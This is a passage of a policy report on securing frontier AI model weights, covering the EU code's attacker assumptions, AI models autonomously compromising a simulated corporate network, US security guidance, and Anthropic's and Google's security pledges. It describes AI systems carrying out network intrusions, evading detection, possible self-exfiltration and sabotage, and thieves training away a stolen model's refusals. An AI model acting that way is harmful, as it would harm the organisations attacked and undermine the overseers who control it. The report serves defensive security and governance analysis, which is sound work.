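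These practical points are good reasons to doubt that a provider must defeat every state operation, but a provider can plan for some state operations without promising to stop them all. Measure 6.2 even allows a provider to phase in its protections as its models become more capable. Common practice does not settle the matter either, because the code's recitals expect appropriate measures to reach at least the "state of the art" in many cases, and the glossary defines that as going beyond what providers generally accept as best practice.

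The more convincing interpretation is that the code requires a signatory to name states as potential attackers only if it has good reason to expect state attacks. That would include the companies with the most capable models. A company whose model only just counts as a systemic-risk model, and is well behind the leaders, has a better case for leaving states out. The AI Office could settle the question, since signatories must interpret the code in line with any guidance it issues on the AI Act.

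A provider that does include states in its goal would do better to describe the operations it covers by size, as the glossary does for criminals, than simply to name "state actors". That phrase would commit it to measures that stop even an OC5 operation, which RAND thought nobody could do in 2024. The goal could instead cover, for instance, state operations of up to 100 people, a year's work and $10 million, and explicitly exclude anything larger. The provider would then have to persuade the AI Office that the remaining risk is acceptable, but both sides would know what it had promised.

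### When AI does the attacking

Measuring an attacker in people, months and euros works only while an attacker with the same resources can do roughly the same amount of hacking each year. Recent tests suggest that, for some kinds of attack, such an attacker can now do far more.

The strongest evidence comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK government's AI Security Institute built to test AI models. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, although the institute had not planted a way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. In April 2026, by contrast, the institute had reported the first success by any model on its simulation of a small, weakly defended company network.

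*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
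|---|---|---|
| Successes in completed runs | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even at the median cost per run, RAND's amateur attacker, who has $1,000 and several days, could pay for five runs. An OC3 attacker with a budget of $1 million could pay for nearly 6,000 runs.

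Cheap attempts matter because an attacker can make many of them and needs only one to succeed. If each attempt on a well-defended company had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 6,000 attempts would be 1 − 0.999^6000, or about 99.8%. The true figure would be lower, perhaps much lower, because real attempts on the same company aren't independent. Failures alert the defenders, and fixing a flaw closes it to later attempts. Even so, a defence that is adequate against a few expensive attempts may not withstand thousands of cheap ones.

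Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test. One was a setup error that gave the model extra access at the start. The outside attacker defined in the code starts with no access, so the model was in a somewhat better position.

No security team was watching the network either, whereas the code requires signatories to have one. This may be the most important limit, because AI models seem to be getting better at breaking in faster than at hiding. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on three groups of tasks. The average success rate rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on evading detection. Irregular also found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets, though it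 was testing the weaker of the two models that beat Zero Energy.

The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. Those safeguards offer less reassurance for weight security than for most other purposes, because a thief who has already stolen one model can train away its refusals and use it to try to steal another, and a state that builds its own models doesn't have to give them any safeguards.

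Finally, the $168 covers only the use of the model, not the cost of obtaining a version without safeguards or setting up attack infrastructure. The test also provides little evidence about attacks that depend on people or physical access, such as bribing an administrator or planting a device in a data centre. But skilled work on breaking into networks has become much cheaper, and that is a large part of what the code's ten professionals would do.

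That leaves two ways to read the glossary. The attacker could be ten professionals with the tools of July 2025, when the code appeared. This would give providers a stable target, but real criminals would soon have better tools. Or the attacker could be ten professionals with whatever tools such a group can get today, including AI. The second reading fits the code better, because the recitals call for interpreting it in light of its purpose so that it keeps up with AI development. Under that reading, providers need stronger security each year even if the wording stays the same.

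Even the second reading doesn't cover every attacker. One person with a very capable model might match ten professionals but lack the "major" attack infrastructure that the definition requires. Such a person belongs among the "other expected threat actors". Providers have good reason to expect more such attackers, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges it highly likely that AI-enabled tools will give a wider range of state and non-state actors the ability to break into networks.

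Measure 6.1 requires a provider to consider its models' capabilities, so its own test results should also affect the choice. OpenAI rates a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if the model can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Constantin reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at launch. As a signatory, OpenAI would struggle to justify a Security Goal that assumes neither attackers nor its own model, acting as an insider, have comparable abilities.

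A provider could include the attacker's assumed tools in its security goal. For example, the goal could specify ten professionals with €1 million and the best AI models such a group could plausibly obtain over the next year. The provider could also record the date and the test results behind that assumption.

The code requires signatories to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, and earlier if they have reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. The Zero Energy results came less than eight months after the first success on the institute's small, weakly defended network. At that pace, a provider that waits for its annual review could spend months relying on outdated assumptions about what attackers can do.

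## Following United States national security guidance and defence contract terms

To keep its assumptions about attackers current, a developer needs to know about attacks that victims and governments keep secret. US national security agencies see more of these than any AI company. They have published advice and offered direct help, and Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write contract terms, but little of this binds a developer that hasn't agreed to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes federal AI policy as relying largely on voluntary evaluations, partnerships with industry and agencies' existing powers.

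The federal documents differ in what happens to a company that ignores them. Nobody can fine a company for ignoring the published guidance, but a contractor that ignores a security clause can lose the contract. A developer can legally decline the government's voluntary review of new models, although events in the summer of 2026 suggest that declining could harm the developer.

### Advice on storing and running models

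*Deploying AI Systems Securely* is the main federal advice on storing weights. NSA (2024) published it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers organisations that run, on their own premises or in a private cloud, AI systems built by someone else. NSA (2024) said it intended the guidance for owners of national security systems and defence companies.

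The guidance does not list developers that run their own models in its stated audience, and it refers readers to an earlier international document for advice on design and development. Its measures still suit developers, because model weights need much the same protection whoever trained them. A developer that lets customers run a model on their own servers could also use the guidance as a checklist for those customers.

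The agencies recommend encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device built to hold them. An intruder who copies the encrypted file can't use it without the key. But a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls that server may be able to read them from its memory.

Access to the weights should be subject to two-person control and two-person integrity, which together mean that nobody can reach or handle them alone. Someone who bribes an administrator to get past even strong encryption would then need a second accomplice. The rule fails if one person can use two people's credentials, so it depends on strong logins. The guidance recommends phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, often a physical security key that responds only to the genuine website, so a fake login page can't capture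 anything useful. Administrators should also use computers reserved for administrative work.

Under the guidance, operators should "aggressively isolate" weight storage, for example in a separate, highly restricted part of the network. They should also switch off hardware communication functions they don't need and guard against attacks that read a device's stray emissions. Interfaces should return no more data than a task requires, which makes it harder to reconstruct a model from its answers.

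Several measures protect against tampering, which RAND left out of its security levels. Digital signatures and checksums let an operator confirm that a model file is the one it approved, and a protected copy of each release lets it restore a known good version. A developer could use these measures to support the part of its Californian framework that covers unauthorised modification.

The guidance sets no security levels and names no specific attacker, and it recommends some hardware protections only "as feasible". A company that follows all of it can't tell from the text whether its defences would stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. The guidance also contains no measures aimed specifically at self-exfiltration, although isolating the model and monitoring the network would help. Its main legal use is probably as evidence, under the EU code, that a signatory's measures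 align with outside guidance.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* was the first publication of the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center. In 2026 the centre replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in its name with "Super Intelligence", and NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* uses the new name throughout. The AI centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, made the same change that year. Readers looking for older guidance may need to search under the old and new names.

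### The warning about distillation

The federal agencies have been more specific about distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to imitate it. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026).

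According to the advisory, the companies spread their requests across developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that hide information about users. They also use a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations" to get round geographical restrictions, and share premium subscriptions among teams of developers. If one route closes, software switches to another.

Some details in the advisory are inexact. According to the advisory, DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the American models it lists as sources include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Later updates to V3 might explain why GPT-5 is listed, but not the dates. The error doesn't undermine the general account of how distillation works, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for the history of a particular model.

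NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three responses:

- detecting suspicious accounts, for example new ones that immediately use their full allowance or subscriptions with far more traffic than one person would generate
- subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful for training
- sharing intelligence between model developers, cloud platforms and resellers

Sharing information matters because a campaign spread over several providers may look like ordinary use to each of them. A developer that changes its answers to suspected customers will give worse answers to any customer it wrongly suspects, and that customer may not find out.

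This work probably needs a different team from the one that guards the developer's stored weights, because the evidence is in billing and usage records.

### Section 1513 and defence contracts

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI and write it into the department's purchasing rules. This could turn federal advice into an obligation for some companies. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces the text.

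The section covers any entity whose contract or other agreement with the department involves developing, deploying, storing or hosting AI that the department acquires. This includes a cloud company that hosts another firm's model for the department. The section has no compute or revenue threshold, so a start-up that sells a small model to the army could be covered while a frontier developer with no defence business is not.

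Its definition of the technology expressly includes model weights, along with source code, training data, evaluation software and details of the methods and algorithms used to develop the system. A defence contractor may therefore have to protect its algorithmic insights as well as its weights.

The rules are less clear if the Pentagon uses a commercial model over the internet and the weights stay on the developer's servers. The definition covers "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying an acquired system, which most naturally includes the weights, but a developer could argue that the department had acquired only access to the system. The interpretation could determine whether a company must bring its main servers up to defence standards or can apply those standards only to a separate copy for military customers. The department will probably have to settle this in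 its regulations.

Security under the framework must be proportionate to the risk to national security or foreign policy if someone stole the technology or tampered with it. The department must give priority to the most capable systems. Its strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to" that of national security systems, the federal systems used for purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons.

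Foreign intelligence services are among the main threats to those systems, so the top tier comes close to a legal requirement to defend against states, something the EU code never makes explicit. The tier is hard to convert into a RAND level because national security systems differ in how well they are protected, and the word "similar" gives the department room for judgement. The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of security against the downside of slowing AI development, which could lead to weaker requirements.

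The department must, as far as feasible, build the framework onto existing programmes. One is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses how contractors protect certain regulated data. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) predicts that CMMC will apply across the whole defence industry. Linking the framework to CMMC could subject a developer's controls to an outside check, which California's law lacks.

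Congress gave the Pentagon no deadline for finishing the framework or changing its contracts. The only fixed date was 16 June 2026, when a status update was due to congressional defence committees. When Crowell & Moring described the section in January 2026, the department had not yet developed the framework. CMMC, the precedent, began with the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 and became final only in autumn 2025. If the AI framework took as long, it would be ready around the end of 2031. It could be ready sooner because the department is extending an existing system.

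Section 1513 creates duties for companies through purchasing rules and contracts, so a contractor should look for the relevant clause in its own agreements and in new tenders to find out what it must do today. It doesn't need to follow the Pentagon's internal progress. It can prepare by listing where it stores the weights of each model it sells to the Pentagon, and which other customers use the same servers.

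### Early access under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a voluntary review for models with advanced hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' cyber capabilities and a framework for working with developers. After consulting other officials, the Director of the NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models.

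A participating developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help to choose those partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The public launch may come later than the release to partners.

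The order does little to improve security at the developer, because a designation comes with no list of controls. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify if it were poor at hacking.

The order does address the security of models that developers submit. Government access must be subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers to examine these terms carefully before opting in, since the order left the details for later. It also warns that developers outside the United States may face objections at home if they submit a model to an American intelligence agency.

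"Access" could mean an account on the developer's servers or a copy of the weights on government servers. An account protects the weights better, but it would be awkward for a classified test, because the questions would pass through the developer's systems and might appear in its logs. The NSA would probably want either a secure facility at the company, run by people with clearances, or its own copy of the weights.

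Giving the agency a copy would put unreleased weights beyond the developer's direct control, while the developer would still have duties under the EU code. Before agreeing, the developer should settle where the agency will keep the copy, who can use it, whether anyone may fine-tune it and when the agency will delete it. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors.

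Giving trusted partners early access is less risky, because they can use a model without holding its weights. But each partner adds people and credentials that an attacker can target, as the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access showed in April 2026.

A designation would also be relevant to which attackers a provider chooses to defend against under the EU code, but US secrecy rules might prevent the provider from telling the AI Office about it.

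### The unpublished August framework

The agencies finished the framework in early August 2026, but the White House decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cited three sources who said only participating companies would receive the details. According to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, those companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia.

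Axios expected the framework to set the rules for government access, including the protections the order called for when models are submitted. Officials also discussed open-source models with the companies, but the sources gave no details. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown what the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could matter to a company that gives Britain's AI Security Institute early access.

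Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test would be easier to train for and might reveal what the NSA considers dangerous. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes publishing the categories of capability that lead to designation while keeping the tests classified. It cites export rules on encryption, which set public thresholds in bits while the government kept its assessment methods secret. With the categories published, a developer could predict whether a model would need review before it finished training the model.

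The secrecy also prevents the framework from becoming a general benchmark, even if its terms are excellent. Only participants know the terms, so other developers can't copy the protections and customers can't judge whether a participant's assurances mean much.

Section 3(c) of the order bars using the order to create a mandatory licence for new models. But on 12 June, ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. De Mooy describes a 19-day shutdown. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a broad release.

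*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these events made the framework voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of US politics, reached a similar conclusion in June. An analysis in Just Security explains that a mandatory licence would have needed statutory authority, and the order invokes none. Export controls have their own statutory basis, which may explain why the administration used them.

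The two cases show that the government can restrict a model without a licensing law, and a developer has to consider that possibility when it decides whether to take part in the framework. They don't prove that a company would be punished for staying out, because Anthropic's models had already caused alarm about hacking and the agencies hadn't yet finished the framework.

### The withdrawn export rule on weights

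The Biden administration had tried to apply export law to model weights more systematically. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Framework for AI Diffusion. *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes*, a critical article in Reason, describes it as a global licensing regime for closed AI models and advanced chips. The framework's model rules covered unpublished weights from training runs of at least 10^26 operations, close to the threshold California later chose.

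An export licence governs a company's deliberate transfers, so the rule wouldn't have stopped a thief directly. But it could have reduced the number of foreign data centres holding copies of the weights, leaving fewer places to attack. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it. A developer planning its data centres today should not treat the rule's licence conditions as current law, but the action against Anthropic shows that it can't ignore export controls.

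### The Playbook bill and direct help from the NSA

None of these measures gives developers a plan for defending against a foreign intelligence service. A House bill from June 2025, H.R. 3919, would require the NSA to write one, an "AI Security Playbook" for defending against states and other highly resourced attackers (congress.wiki, 2025).

Under the bill, the NSA would look for weak points at advanced AI data centres and leading developers, and identify which assets would do the most harm if stolen, such as weights and core research insights. It would then set out ways to detect, stop and respond to attacks. Some of the methods could be classified, but the agency would have to publish a guide that any company could use. Congress would receive a progress report within 90 days and a final report within 270.

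The bill also calls for a study of when security needs might require heavy government involvement. The study would include a hypothetical plan for building highly secure AI systems under government control. The Playbook would bring no new rules or enforcement powers, but it would give developers a public account of how the NSA thinks a company should defend itself against OC4 and OC5 operations. Neither the EU code nor the 2024 guidance provides this.

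The president has since ordered some related work without waiting for a statute. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued on 5 June 2026, directs the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service suggests this work could include information sharing, joint testing and technical support.

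Public debate over the need for that help began the following month. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that former officials had told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies weren't keeping pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

On 8 December 2026 the NSA confirmed that it was working with AI companies against foreign intelligence services. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that these services "are actively targeting [the companies'] models, research, and people". The agency denied slowing technology down. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency didn't say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research, as earlier reports had alleged.

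The quoted statement doesn't name any companies or describe any particular form of help, so it is weak evidence that their security has improved. But now that the US government has publicly confirmed that state attackers are targeting the industry, a leading American signatory of the EU code would find it very hard to argue to the AI Office that such attackers aren't among the "other expected threat actors".

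### Whether the government should take responsibility

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must stop leaving the security of frontier developers to private business decisions and treat it as a national security responsibility. One reason to agree is that the developer pays for better security, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on the public. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025), a think tank, calls the industry's underinvestment in defences against states a "clear market failure".

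The government also has resources that companies can't buy. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* argues that federal intelligence and cybersecurity expertise could help developers secure their systems. For example, an agency may know that a foreign intelligence service approached an engineer at a conference, when the employer thinks the conversation was harmless. RAND thought SL5 would require this kind of help, among other things.

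War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) points out that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. If the government waits for a theft to prove that companies' security is inadequate, the defences will not be ready until long after the weights have been stolen.

According to War on the Rocks, supporters of voluntary methods reply that companies already have strong incentives to act responsibly and don't want China to dominate the technology. This argument is convincing for ordinary theft, since a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has good reason to keep thieves out. But it has less reason to pay for the much more expensive defences against an OC5 operation, particularly if its competitors don't.

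Other arguments for voluntary methods hold even if companies' motives are suspect. Strict rules could hold back small firms and slow innovation. A rule that takes six years to write may be out of date by the time it is issued, while advice can be changed much more quickly. An agency that asks for cooperation may also learn things that companies would hide from a regulator. Critics of the August framework reasonably fear that a government that takes charge of security will use that power to decide which companies may release their models.

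*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of organising the relationship. It draws on a study of seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and on interviews with experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. The table gives the paper's ratings, which are judgements rather than measurements.

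| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in keeping industry's burden low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces on all high-risk developers | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for developers that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

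Current federal policy mostly resembles the last row. Section 1513 would move defence suppliers towards the second row. Mitch and colleagues see two weaknesses in that approach: the rules cover only companies that want federal business, and very strict requirements could drive those companies away. The Pentagon can also reduce coverage itself by excluding suppliers. The Center for American Progress describes the administration's court fight to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That designation could keep a leading developer out of the contracts that contain the security terms.

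The choice depends mainly on how much harm a theft could do and how strong an attacker the country wants developers to stop. Companies have the motive and the means to protect themselves against criminals and most insiders, so advice backed by a law such as California's may be enough for those threats. The case for federal responsibility is much stronger for the largest state operations, because a company lacks the intelligence reports needed to anticipate an attack and can't capture the full benefit of stopping it. Congress could answer the critics' most serious objection by requiring security against those operations without giving the president power over model releases.

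For now, a developer that wants federal help against foreign intelligence services has to arrange it by agreement. It should record which of its defences depend on that help and what it would do without it, because an agency that voluntarily provides threat warnings or testing can stop doing so.

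## Reading the security pledges developers make in their own frameworks

A developer writes its own safety framework and can rewrite it, but SB 53 obliges a large frontier developer to comply with the version it has published. The exact wording of a security pledge therefore matters. Five parts determine what a pledge is worth:

- the trigger, usually a capability threshold that a model must reach before the pledge applies
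- the attacker the company intends to stop
- the controls it lists
- the exceptions
- who can change the pledge, and how

A company can hardly break a security pledge that doesn't say which attackers it is meant to stop. Exceptions deserve almost as much attention, because a footnote can remove much of what the main text promises.

A company's best-known policy may not be the document that California would enforce. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) leaves the requirements of California's SB 53 to separate compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) exists alongside its older Preparedness Framework. The newer document uses both the EU's term "systemic risk" and California's term "critical safety incident", and its security section is about two pages long. Anyone checking a company's obligations under California law should start with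 the compliance document, though the older policies are still worth reading for the reasoning behind the promises.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's pledge to protect its model weights is based on a standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which it first applied in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that Anthropic hadn't yet determined whether the model had reached the threshold that requires this standard, which is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The company acted early so that it could test and refine the protections before it had to rely on them.

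Anthropic's previous standard, ASL-2, aimed to stop opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic set out which attackers that includes in its full report on activating ASL-3.

| | Covered by ASL-3 | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state groups | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies | About ten groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from undisclosed software flaws |
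| States | Broad campaigns that don't single out Anthropic | Operations aimed at Anthropic, for example through new methods of attack or a compromised insider |
| Insiders | Staff without access to the systems that process weights | Staff who have such access or can request it, and insiders compromised by a state |

Insiders are classed as "basic" or "sophisticated" by their access rather than their skill. An engineer who can request an hour on the relevant server is a sophisticated insider, but someone in the sales department is a basic one even if they are a skilled hacker. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, who are the people best placed to steal the weights.

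Anthropic adopted this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month that it activated ASL-3. Its policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) describes the change as a minor revision. In the policy's changelog, the company argued that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) was more likely than theft to give them that access. It also argued that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights, so they didn't add much to the risk.

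The argument about numbers is weak. Having few such employees makes a theft less likely, but if even one posts the weights online, anyone can get an unguarded copy. The exclusion also fits badly with the EU code, whose definition of an insider includes senior researchers and managers. Anthropic has signed the code, so it has to plan for the people ASL-3 leaves out.

Some of Anthropic's controls hinder attackers. Staff who need the model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. This process was one of more than 100 new controls, including others that block unapproved software on company devices and require extra review of changes to sensitive code. Anthropic also uses decoys to reveal intruders, and its 2024 plans included fake model weights.

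The most distinctive control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte per second. A thief would need about 23 days to copy them out, which gives the security team a good chance of noticing. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the time to about six days. Anthropic called its limits preliminary in 2025 and gave no figure, so outsiders can't do this calculation for its real models.

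The standard also called for roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks, and Anthropic reported 5.2%. Cloud companies that host its models have to apply equivalent controls, including access logs and protection against their own insiders.

More than a year later, Anthropic's offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the company's report of that name. An insider who knew about these gaps could exploit them.

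### The Mythos Preview access case

*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes an April 2026 breach in which an unauthorised group reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access but apparently didn't take the weights. The model's hacking ability made it an attractive target. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for $50 a run or less.

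The case shows that a restricted release depends on the security of every organisation that receives access. A company can guard its own servers perfectly and still lose control over who uses a model because a contractor mishandles its credentials. The case also shows that an intruder may not need the weights. Someone who wants to find software flaws this month gets most of the benefit from a working login, without paying for the computers to run a stolen copy.

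The case provides very little evidence of how well Anthropic guards the weights themselves. As far as the account shows, the group never tried to get past the two-person approval or the limits on outgoing data, so those controls weren't tested. The case would be stronger evidence against them if the contractor's credentials had also given access to a system that stored weights, but nothing in the account suggests they did.

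The EU code's security commitment deals with this kind of incident. California's clause on weights doesn't clearly apply, because the group didn't alter or move the weights.

### What version 3 of Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when the company activated ASL-3, committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment with two lists, one of what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table gives the parts of version 3.4 most relevant to security.

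| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Model significantly helps people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Model can replace the scarce experts needed to make new chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
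| Staff rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage | Report on capabilities, behaviour and monitoring | Strong evidence against sabotage, probably including limits on what AI systems can reach inside the company |
| Model automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Complete ambitious security research projects and monitor all critical AI development | Security roughly in line with SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

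The second row contains the largest gap. Anthropic believes that a model able to replace rare weapons experts needs protection against well-resourced attackers, at about SL4. For its own models at that threshold, it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which does not cover state operations aimed at the company. It may well exceed this, but failing to do so would not break the policy.

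The table has no row for hacking ability, so a model's cyber skills don't by themselves trigger stronger protection of its weights. This omission is notable because Anthropic kept Mythos 5 invitation-only but offered the public Fable 5, which has the same weights. Fable 5 has more filters to block dangerous requests, but they are separate from the weights, so a thief who copied the weights would have Mythos 5 without the filters.

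Anthropic defends version 3 as an answer to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, and that if a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development. The company also found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. It now prefers to specify which attackers a developer should consider and what kind of argument the developer should make about the risk.

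The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. He says the company promises to make a good argument and then judges that argument itself. GovAI is more sympathetic in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It values the new public reports and goals, though they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. But GovAI worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

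Both objections are especially strong for weight security. A customer can test whether a chatbot refuses dangerous questions, but can't test whether a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights. A firm standard written in advance therefore matters more here than in areas where outsiders can check the results.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who manages the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of the changes. It made four sets of changes between April and July 2026, so citations should include the version number.

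Two of the changes in version 3.4 relate to security. One requires Anthropic to share the full text of its risk reports with at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance received it. With fewer readers, the most sensitive details are less likely to leak, but there are also fewer people who can object if the public version is misleading.

The company also revised its definition of dramatically faster AI research, which determines when the SL4 recommendation applies. One way to meet the threshold is for progress to reach double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate means fitting two years' growth into one. If models normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year on some measure of effective scale, the doubled rate is a factor of 81 (9 × 9). Version 3.4 clarifies that the threshold isn't met if AI speeds up research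 but other factors slow it by as much, although a thief might still find such a model extremely useful.

### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, covers the models of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. It attaches a RAND level to each capability threshold, which makes it much easier to compare with other standards.

| Threshold | Recommended security | Google's main reasoning |
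|---|---|---|
| Helps low- to medium-resourced actors cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | Those actors are unlikely to be able to steal the model at OC3 level |
| Gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe harm | SL2+ | States might want the model, but automated defences can adapt |
| Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | SL2+ | Harm develops more slowly, and society can defend itself |
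| Has substantially accelerated AI progress | SL3 | A thief could advance faster, but much of the gain comes from surrounding systems |
| Can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computers could soon build far more powerful models |

Google invented SL2+, which starts from SL2 and adds measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors", such as background checks, a dedicated insider risk team and round-the-clock incident response. These two threats are close to the two attackers that the EU code names, so SL2+ may be nearer to SL3 than its name suggests. Google uses RAND's levels only for their goals and principles, not for their specific controls, so it could claim to have reached SL3 under this framework without having every control that RAND lists for that level.

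The reasoning for the weapons threshold assumes that whoever steals the weights will also use them. A small terrorist group probably couldn't break into Google, but a criminal gang could steal the weights and sell them, or an employee could leak them. The assumption is also becoming less reliable as hacking gets cheaper. In the Zero Energy tests, AI models compromised a hardened test network for a few hundred dollars, which makes a group's budget a poor predictor of what it can steal.

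The exceptions are broad. Google may develop or deploy a model without reaching the recommended level if it judges existing security adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models. It may also do so if it decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The first exception could lower standards, because if each company may settle for the security its competitors provide, none of them has to improve.

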